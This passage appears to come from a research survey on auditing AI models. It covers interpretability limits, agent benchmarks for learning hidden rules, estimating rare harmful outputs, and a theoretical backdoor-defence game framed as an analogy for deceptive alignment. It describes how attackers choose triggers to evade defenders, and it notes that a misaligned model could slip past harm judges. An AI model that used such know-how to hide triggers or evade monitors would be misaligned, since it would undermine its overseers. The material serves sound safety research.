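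He and colleagues offer statistical guarantees for larger models. They tested claims that some set of at most *k* attention heads is enough, using seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. They certified 220 of 223 such claims, each with a 5% limit on the chance of certifying a false claim, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more interventions, because the investigator has to rule out every candidate instead of finding one that works. Ruling out all the individual heads of a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

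This is consistent with the hardness theorems for two reasons. The candidate sets come from a search that is not guaranteed to find one that works, and a set passes if it succeeds on more than a chosen share of prompts from a fixed distribution. As with the PAC standard, a set of heads can pass while failing on every prompt that contains a rare phrase.

Asiaee provides similar guarantees for interchange-intervention accuracy and notes that they also depend on the choice of interventions. An algorithm that predicts the network well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped may do badly when the chance is 50%. Such a guarantee shows how well one explanation fits, but another explanation may fit equally well.

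### How much the ambiguity matters

One reply to Méloux's results is that an investigator may not need a unique explanation. To predict outputs, any explanation that is right on every input is enough, even if 84 other circuits would have served as well. This doesn't hold for every purpose, since someone who plans to remove *v*₂ needs to know more than that *v*₁ is sufficient on its own.

 The reply also fails against Sutter and colleagues' experiments, in which the algorithm fitted models that could not do the task at all.

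Restricting the alignment map is a better answer to those experiments. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and approached 100% only at the end. Testing the map on new cases also helps. When they trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorized names instead of finding a variable that the model uses.

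Whether linear maps are enough depends on how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that store information this way. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps can also mislead researchers by linking causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable they are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

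So restricted maps and new test cases can eliminate many spurious explanations, but they do not guarantee that only one will remain. The three algorithms that fit the copying layer need no learned map and pass on every possible input.

The best argument for giving an auditor white-box access is that internals can reveal a condition that sampled conversations would almost never trigger. This argument depends little on whether the internals single out one explanation. Weiss and colleagues similarly used a recurrent network's state vectors to find counterexamples that random sampling missed. If an assistant discloses a password after a five-token phrase, something in its weights has to respond to that phrase. An investigator who finds this mechanism may learn that an exception exists without trying 10²⁵ phrases, and perhaps without working out the phrase.

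The investigator may not find the components that recognize the phrase, and a standard circuit search could hide them. They don't affect the output on conversations without the phrase, so if the sample contains only such conversations, a search for the smallest circuit would remove them. The remaining circuit would match the assistant on every conversation in the sample, but it would always refuse, even when a conversation contains the phrase.

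## How well AI agents learn hidden rules by experiment

The theorems limit even a perfect investigator, and AI agents are not perfect. Finite automata are convenient for measuring how far they fall short, because L\* and its successors set a known standard. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to identify 80 hidden automata with two to nine states. At each step, an agent could make a membership query or propose a whole automaton, and it received a counterexample if the proposal was wrong. Its budget was twice the number of queries that the more efficient of L\* and TTT needed for the same automaton.

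L\* and TTT learned every automaton. No language model learned more than 25% of those with eight or nine states. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used 45.8% more queries than TTT even when it succeeded. These agents had a perfect teacher, which a real investigator lacks. The teacher also helped by giving counterexamples at most three letters longer than the shortest possible.

Gemini relied heavily on the teacher. One two-state target accepted every word over {*a*, *b*} that contains at least one *b*. Gemini first proposed an automaton that rejects everything and got the counterexample *bba*. It then proposed one that accepts everything and got *aaa*. Its third proposal was right. L\* needed six queries for this target and TTT needed nine, so guessing can save queries when the rule is a natural one. But in 92.5% of its runs, Gemini made more equivalence queries than the target had states,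 which L\* never does. An agent that guesses this much would struggle without a teacher to correct it.

### Poor questions and poor conclusions

An agent can fail because it asked the wrong questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the answers. To tell these failures apart, Menaged and colleagues gave the record of each failed run to three older algorithms that learn automata from a fixed list of labeled words. Such algorithms typically start with a large automaton that memorizes the list, then merge its states as long as the result still fits every label. If at least one of the three found the right automaton, the record contained enough evidence and the agent had failed at reasoning. If none did, the researchers classified the failure as one of planning.

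All six models failed in both ways, but planning failures made up most of the weaker models' failures and a smaller share of the stronger models'. This division is approximate because finding the smallest automaton that fits a list is NP-hard and the merging algorithms rely on rules of thumb, so some records on which all three failed may still have contained enough evidence.

The agents also lost track of what they had already learned. Menaged and colleagues call a query uninformative if it repeats an earlier one or proposes an automaton that contradicts an answer already in the record. L\* and TTT never make such queries. After about 60 steps, they made up roughly 20% of the queries from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent of the models. (The label is slightly harsh, because a proposal that contradicts the record can still draw a new counterexample.)

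Part of the gap came from the tight query budget. When the budget doubled from what the better classic algorithm needed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate across all the automata rose from 0% to 55%, while Gemini's rose only a little. DeepSeek might have improved further with more queries.

More importantly, the agents could not run code and did not keep their reasoning between steps, so at each step they had to work everything out again from a growing list of queries and answers. An agent with ordinary programming tools could write L\* in a few dozen lines, or install a library that contains it, and learn all 80 automata. The experiment therefore measures how well the models reason unaided, and its results don't set an upper limit on what agents can do.

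### Letting a program check the hypothesis

A simple program can catch a hypothesis that contradicts known examples. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* tested this with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns that can describe the same languages as finite automata. The models often proposed expressions that misclassified examples in their own prompt. The researchers added a loop that checks each proposal against every known example and sends any mistakes back to the model before the proposal goes to the teacher.

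Combined with counterexamples and instructions to reflect on earlier errors, this loop raised success on the hardest expressions from 3.2% to 38.1% in one collection and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The baseline was ordinary prompting without counterexamples, so the loop accounts for only part of the gain.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, applied a similar check to games with unknown rules. Their agent writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The system replays the entire history of the game through this program and reports every wrong prediction. The agent can then use the program to search for a plan without using up moves. When the agent carries out the plan, the system stops it as soon as an outcome differs from the program's prediction.

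On the 25 public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the language model Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with its usual coding tools and 99.2% with Schema. The score compares how many actions an agent needs with how many first-time human players need. The usual tools already let the model run code and keep notes, so the improvement came from how Schema organized the work.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest games.

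| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No check against the history | 62.3% |
| No planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop at the first wrong prediction | 52.4% |

In one game, the agent without the history check revised its program to fit the current level better, which reduced the program's agreement with the whole history from 97.7% to 65.2%.

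*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a purer test of discovery, with 70 text games that hide both their rules and their goals. In one game, the player makes membership queries, asking whether chosen strings satisfy a secret rule, and then has to classify new strings. Other rules are conditional, such as one that lets lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. It won 69 when given a short description of the rules, so finding the rules was clearly the main obstacle.

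Newer models do much better. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games, and Battleday and colleagues already described Gemini 3.1 Pro as a generation old. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. With the most reasoning allowed, it won 19 without Schema and 21 with it. With medium reasoning, it won 11 without Schema and 19 with it. Menaged and colleagues' results for Gemini therefore probably understate what the best current models can do on automata, even without code.

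Tools do not always help, though. Battleday and colleagues found that general-purpose agent software gave the models no advantage over a bare interface in the comparisons they could make on the harder games.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested ten agents on working out the mechanism of a chemical reaction. The stronger ones outperformed two standard methods for choosing experiments: Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads experiments evenly over the possible settings. This is consistent with the results on automata, because these two methods are general-purpose, whereas L\* uses the exact structure of its targets. The weaker agents could often tell which hypotheses remained possible but were less reliable at designing an experiment to distinguish between them.

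### Describing parts of a network

FIND, the 2023 benchmark that introduced automated interpretability agents, tests them on functions that imitate parts of neural networks. Like automata and games, they have rules that someone wrote down. Schwettmann and colleagues built more than 2,000 of these functions, including numeric formulas, string operations, "entity" functions that respond to words about a concept, and "relation" functions that map, for example, a gemstone to its color. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

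| Functions and grading | Agent alone | Fixed examples only | Examples, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, agent's code | 33% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, agent's code | 23% | not tested | not tested |
| Strings, description in words | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Entities, description in words | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relations, description in words | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The two scores for strings depend heavily on the grading. The code had to give exactly the right output, but a description only had to help a second model pick the right example out of three, which that model could do a third of the time by guessing.

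Agents searched too narrowly when the hidden function responded to entities. They tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help find a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Giving the agent a list of ten words, two of them relevant, raised the score on these functions to 89%, and letting it experiment after seeing the list did not raise the score further.

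In another case, the agent had all the evidence it needed but still gave the wrong answer. The numeric function it was testing stays near 9.7 for low inputs and drops to 0.7 at around 6. The agent tried every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then reported that the drop occurs between −6 and 0.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that experiments on individual neurons in image models. MAIA can look up the real images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones, and edit them, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. Real neurons have no known correct labels to compare with, so the researchers tested whether labels predicted a neuron's responses.

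1. For each neuron, they collected one label from MAIA, one from a program that only looks at fixed examples, and one from a human expert.
2. A language model turned the three labels into 42 descriptions of images, half of which should activate the neuron if the label was right.
3. For each label, another model chose the seven descriptions that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least.
4. The researchers generated these images and measured the neuron's response to them.

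MAIA's labels predicted the responses better than the non-interactive program's and often as well as the experts'. However, the test can miss something that all the labels leave out, because its images come from the proposed labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but all three labels mention only trains, the test will probably not include a dog.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) shows with a guessing game why testing only cases one expects to fit the rule can fail completely. If the hidden rule is "animal" and the player believes it is "mammal", every mammal the player tries gets a yes. The player can discover the mistake only by trying something that is not a mammal, such as a frog.

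More recent agents form better hypotheses, but they still have trouble testing them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* evaluated its agent, HYVE, on 84 small transformers. Each had been trained to follow a short written program, so the researchers knew how it worked. Depending on the language model it used, HYVE assigned 67% to 79% of components to the correct one of five broad roles. Its best score for stating what the whole circuit does was 83%.

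Human raters judged that nearly all the stronger models' initial hypotheses were well supported by what the agent had observed. The problems came later, in designing tests and running code. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts, but its tests were less likely to settle the question.

Good results on small circuits also did not always carry over to a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best explanations on the benchmark, but when the researchers tried HYVE on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, Gemini described only one of ten components correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight. Gemini had treated signals that merely accompanied the answer as causes of it.

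### Why agreement with experts is weak evidence

When no one knows the right description, researchers often check whether an agent reproduces a published human one. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuit analyses, then explained why the scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The agent came fairly close to the experts, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one pass, without designing any experiments.

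One reason may be that Claude had already memorized some of the answers. It could list from memory the attention heads and their published roles for a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right name. It never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis, and it mostly avoided the published terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed this. It could also guess plausible roles for some other tasks without any experiments.

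To test how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled ones. Accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. So the agent used the evidence, but it could have withstood smaller amounts of scrambling either through memory or because patterns were still visible.

Published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete, as with the supposed "previous-token head" in Pythia-160M.

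Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights (KQ) that determines where it looks and another (OV) that determines what information it passes on. The test swaps each set separately and defines the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

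where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token. An agent's grouping of heads scores well if heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is the average of (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), which lies between −1 and 1.

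On the five tasks they tested this way, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's groupings between −0.13 and 0.07, and the experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the experts'. The test is useful for choosing among several runs of an agent, but it scores only the groupings, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly and described every group wrongly would not lose any points.

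Testing agents on circuits with known workings avoids the problems of memorization and faulty expert labels, but a correct answer still doesn't show that the agent tested anything. On 31 of the HYVE tasks, HYVE and the coding agent Claude Code each identified what the circuit does in 77% of cases. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 tasks and relied on observation alone in 12. In the other 4, it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network, so its answers may be right about the behavior but are not evidence about the mechanism.

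### What a perfect agent still could not do

A better agent could avoid every failure that Menaged and colleagues observed, and with enough queries it would not need their teacher. Two different automata with at most nine states each always give different answers on some word of at most 16 letters. A two-letter alphabet gives only 131,071 words up to that length, so a program given the limit on states could try them all.

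Even a perfect agent would need at least 48 yes-or-no answers, on average, to identify a language chosen at random from those over two letters whose smallest automaton has nine states, because there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ such languages. That is relatively few queries, and these automata are too small to show the serious limits. For example, if a nine-state automaton accepts only a single secret string over two letters, there are only 128 possibilities for that string.

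Most of the exceptions in FIND are also easy to find with a systematic search. Some of its numeric functions have an exception on an interval at least 5 wide, and the agent may try inputs from −128 to 128, so 52 evenly spaced queries would be enough to land in every such interval. This works because the exceptions have a known minimum size. The password assistant's exception covers a single five-token phrase, so even a perfect agent without a teacher might need 10²⁵ trials.

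Checking hypotheses against the record does not help with this assistant either, since the program "always refuse" would pass Schema's history check. An agent with a wrong theory of a game usually finds out because it gets stuck or loses, but an auditor whose description omits the secret phrase may never see a wrong prediction. Players can also find the games' rules (at least one person solved each DiG-bench game on the first attempt), whereas someone who plants a secret phrase wants nobody to find it.

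Better algorithms for handling unreliable answers still need a teacher. *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query* (Chen et al., 2026) presents a relative of L\* that tolerates wrong answers to membership queries, but the proof that it reaches the right automaton still assumes perfect answers to equivalence queries. In addition, no agent can decide between explanations that fit every possible experiment equally well.

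Knowledge of the world may still give language models an advantage over L\* on real targets. The lower bounds for combination locks assume that every phrase is equally plausible, but a person who plants a phrase may choose a slogan, a date or a line from a song. An agent that tries such phrases first could find the right one after thousands of attempts instead of 10²⁵. This knowledge would not help if the person picked five tokens at random.

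## Goals weaker than a complete description

An auditor may only need to check a single property of a model, such as whether the output ignores part of the input, or to estimate how often the model does something harmful without finding out what triggers it. An auditor can also try to flag inputs that meet a hidden condition as they arrive, without first discovering the condition. Each of these goals can be much easier than learning a full description of the model, but each gives up something that a faithful description would provide.

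### Testing for one property

A property tester uses membership queries to distinguish a target that has the property from one that is ε-far from it, meaning it differs from every function with the property on more than a fraction ε of inputs. *Almost Optimal Proper Learning and Testing Polynomials* (2022) gives this definition and traces such tests of yes-or-no functions to Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld and to Rubinfeld and Sudan. If the target fits neither case, the tester may give either answer.

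Testing never takes many more queries than learning. As *On active and passive testing* (2013) explains, an investigator can first learn a description that has the property and that, if the target has it too, should be wrong on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs. The investigator then compares the description with the target on a number of random inputs proportional to 1/ε. No description with the property can agree that closely with a target that is ε-far from having it, so the comparison distinguishes the two cases.

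Often testing is far cheaper. Suppose the property is being a parity, a function that outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. With *n* input bits there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and each answer provides at most one bit of information, so learning the subset takes at least *n* queries in the worst case. To test for the property, the investigator picks two random inputs *x* and *y* and checks whether

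*f*(*x*) ⊕ *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* ⊕ *y*).

A parity passes every check, while a function that is ε-far from every parity fails at least a fraction ε of them. For ε = 1%, 459 checks (1,377 queries) detect such a function with 99% probability, whatever the number of input bits. Learning a parity takes fewer queries than this for 100 input bits, but a million queries for a million bits.

*Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026) similarly proves that many classes of functions that depend on only *k* of their *n* inputs can be tested with a number of queries that depends on *k* and ε but not on *n*.

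This advantage can disappear if the investigator has to use realistic inputs. *Active Property Testing* (2011) considers testers that can only query inputs from a pool drawn from a given distribution. For them, checking whether a function copies one of its *n* input bits is as hard as finding which bit it copies.

Property testing is of little use for the password assistant. "Always refuses" is a property, but an assistant that makes an exception for one phrase in a billion is not ε-far from always refusing for any practical ε, so a tester may pass it. Black-box checking, by contrast, counts a single violation as a failure. A better tester can't improve much on random trials and the zero-failure bound, because testing generally takes at least on the order of 1/ε queries.

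### Estimating how often a rare behavior occurs

The number of random samples needed to estimate a probability *p* depends on *p*, not on the network's complexity. About 100/*p* samples give a typical error of 10% of *p*. For a behavior that occurs once in a billion runs, this means about 100 billion runs, and the investigator needs a reliable way to tell whether the behavior occurred in each one.

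Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied whether access to a network's internals can reduce the number of queries needed. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, where they work, presents this kind of estimation as a possible way to limit a model's worst-case behavior. They fed random inputs to transformers with one, two or four layers and always took the most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often a given token came out. The chosen tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, in which even a token with probability 10⁻⁵ appears less than once on average.

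Two of their four methods used importance sampling. These methods searched for inputs that produce the target token, sampled such inputs more often than they would normally occur, and gave each a smaller weight to compensate. The other two extrapolated from activations. One of these split each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combined parts from different runs. This gave 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 runs, but it relied on the assumption that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did best, and all the methods beat random sampling.

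Later work casts some doubt on the success of the search methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens these methods often find no triggering input and return an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities, so six stages that each keep a tenth of the candidates give an estimate of one in a million. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate, so an auditor worried about catastrophic failures might well prefer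 it.

Estimation can also work where search is hopeless. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a particular 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives the right probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In the same way, an investigator who understood enough of an assistant's internals might estimate, without finding the phrase, how often random openings unlock the password. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods using internals are more promising than black-box ones for estimating such probabilities.

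In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's expected output without running any inputs through it. They start from the mean and variance of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how the weights transform these and some finer features of the distribution. On networks with 256 units per layer, the method estimated probabilities around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. The same amount of computation would allow only 5,695 random samples. However, these networks had random weights. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues expect to need information about the training process as well, and they have no comparable guarantee.

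### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer who has seen no failures in a few thousand test queries may want to know what will happen over millions. A query that draws a refusal every time in a short test may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, bases its forecasts on this chance, which it calls the query's elicitation probability. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that −log *Q*(*n*) follows a power law in *n* for large *n*, and they fit it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

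For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 should elicit the behavior about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

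The researchers tested this on queries asking how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

These forecasts are useful, but Jones and colleagues tested them only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with queries from the same distribution. The method also relies on the tail being smooth, so that queries that nearly work can be used to predict ones that do. The password assistant doesn't meet this condition. If every opening except the secret phrase has practically no chance of unlocking the password, the forecast for a billion openings will be close to zero, even though the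 secret phrase is among them and works every time.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples, so most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model would need. They change the model's activations to make it more likely to comply, sample replies from this altered version, and reweight them. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as 1/1,000 of a reply. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

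They also showed how much a tester can miss by taking only one reply per query. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around refusals.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
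| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

(The single attempt always took the most probable next token.)

Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases. The lower estimate is hard to check because the comparison by ordinary sampling used only 10,000 replies, but harmful replies did appear sooner for the paraphrases with the highest estimates. The probability for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another. However, Angell and colleagues could use estimates for 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70% fairly well.

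Their method requires access to the weights and a second model to judge which replies are harmful. They point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways the judge does not detect.

Newer methods are designed to work without an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model and shifts effort during generation toward the most informative partial replies. Its introduction still describes the field as being at an early stage.

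### Flagging one input when it arrives

A backdoor is an alteration that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can distinguish some altered models from clean ones. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore also gives the defender a particular input that may or may not be the trigger. It defines the task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1, which could stand for "refuse" and "disclose".

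1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution *D* over inputs and a clean function *f* from a class *F*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input from *D*, or *f*\* with *x*\*. The defender has to work out which.

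The defender has white-box access to the function and can run it on random inputs from *D*. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ.

Flagging an input that contains the trigger can be much easier than finding the trigger. Let *f* be the assistant that always refuses, and let *f*\* behave the same way except that it discloses the password after one random phrase. A defender who receives the phrase runs the assistant on it once and sees a disclosure. The defender then tries a few random openings, sees only refusals, and flags the input.

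### Why the trigger must be random

It matters that the attacker chooses *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose the attacker could choose *f* afterward, and *F* consisted of assistants that each disclose the password after exactly one phrase. The attacker would pick the assistant that discloses after *x*\* as the clean one, and an assistant with a different random phrase as the altered one. The two would disagree on *x*\*, as the rules require, because the attacker had removed the disclosure after *x*\* instead of adding it.

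In both cases the defender receives an assistant with one random secret phrase and, almost always, an unrelated opening that the assistant refuses. The two cases are indistinguishable, so no method can do better than guessing. To prevent this, the attacker has to commit to *f* first and then make the alteration work for a randomly chosen trigger.

### The VC dimension and the best possible defense

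How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible combination of answers on that set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If *F* contains every assistant with at most *k* secret phrases, its VC dimension is *k*. For any combination of answers on *k* openings, some assistant in the class gives those answers, but no assistant discloses the password on all of *k* + 1 openings. For a network, the VC dimension cannot exceed the number of bits that store its weights, because shattering *d* inputs requires 2ᵈ different functions.

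Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The ½ comes from guessing. Their proof puts the best confidence between 1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε whenever these are above ½. For *d* = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, that is between 98.5% and 99.95%. For ε = one in a thousand, the defender can do hardly better than toss a coin.

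The defender's method is to predict what the clean function would have answered and to compare.

1. Run the given function on *m* − 1 random inputs from *D*.
2. From these answers alone, predict the answer on the suspicious input. An algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an error rate of at most *d*/*m* if the answers all come from one function in the class.
3. Repeat with new samples many times, and flag the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

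The sample must be large enough to give a good prediction, but small enough that it probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. Christiano and colleagues choose *m* to be about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input. Voting then removes almost all the effect of these samples. The remaining average failure probability is about 3*d*/*m*, which is less than 15*d*ε.

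No method can do much better, because the attacker can use a set of inputs that the class shatters. The clean function gives random answers on this set, and the attacker reverses its answer on the trigger. The altered answers look just as random, and the answers on the other inputs give no information about the clean function's answer on the trigger.

Rarer triggers help the defender here, although they are harder for an auditor to find in advance. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has a VC dimension *d* of at most 128 billion. For a random five-token phrase, ε is 10⁻²⁵, so *d*ε is at most about 10⁻¹⁴ and the defender should almost always win. But if the VC dimension is near that limit, each prediction needs hundreds of billions of sample inputs or more, and the prediction algorithm takes exponential time.

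### Defenders with limited computing time

Defendability and learnability differ once there is a time limit. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learner to make the predictions.

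A class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered function to choose and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues extend this to a class where alterations do exist, and admit that the example is contrived. They leave open whether any natural class has this property.

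Efficient defense is impossible for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, a class that includes practically any program with a time limit. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that an efficient program can scramble circuits so thoroughly that no one can tell which of two circuits with the same behavior a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing. The alteration in the proof changes a single answer out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. As with the cryptographic limits on learning, an efficient defender has the information it needs but not enough time to use it.

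Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after checking *k* different bits receives a 2⁻ᵏ share of them. The defender runs the tree once on the suspicious input and flags that input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

This works because a shallow leaf covers many inputs. If the trigger reached a shallow leaf in both the clean and the altered tree, the two leaves would share many inputs, and the trees would disagree on all of them, exceeding the limit ε. A random input rarely reaches a very deep leaf in a tree of moderate size. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender flags any input whose path checks at least 17 different bits, and the guarantee holds for ε below 10⁻¹⁰.

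The defense takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no sample inputs, whereas a learner has to see many answers. Christiano and colleagues call the defense mechanistic because it examines how the tree reached its answer. It may be hard to extend to other classes. Thomas Read found two Boolean formulas that differ on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender who looked for a gate receiving an unusual combination would not detect the trigger.

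### Hidden objectives and the random trigger

The theorem does not cover an attacker who needs only one particular trigger to work, such as a slogan or a date. That attacker can choose a trigger on which the clean model's behavior is already irregular and hard to predict. The theorem also does not cover faults in the original model, because the game defines correct behavior as whatever *f* does.

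Christiano and colleagues wanted to learn about a model that acquires its own hidden objective in training and behaves well only while it detects signs of being trained. In this analogy, *D* is the training distribution, *f* is a cooperative model, *f*\* is the deceptive one, and *x*\* is an input on which it stops cooperating. Checking inputs as they arrive is realistic, because developers can monitor a deployed model. But the premise that the trigger is drawn at random does not fit, because which inputs set off the bad behavior depends on the model's architecture and training data. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that the theorems apply to such models only as far as the analogy holds.

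The mismatch matters most for the predict-and-vote defense, which makes its predictions with functions learned from the suspect model's answers on typical inputs. If ordinary training produced a hidden objective once, a similar learning process might produce it again, and the predictors could then agree with the model on the input they should flag. More votes would not help, because the predictors could all be wrong in the same way.

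Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might detect the part of a model that infers it is no longer in training, but they have few examples so far. A developer has the advantage of access to the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. Even in the proof about circuits, a defender who knew how the attacker had built the clean function could easily detect the trigger.

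## Why behavior may not reveal an objective

Even an investigator who could predict everything a model does might not know its objective, because different objectives can produce the same behavior. In practice, investigators see only what a model does in tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

### Many rewards fit one behavior

Researchers often represent an objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state that an agent can reach. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its environment and its optimal behavior there.

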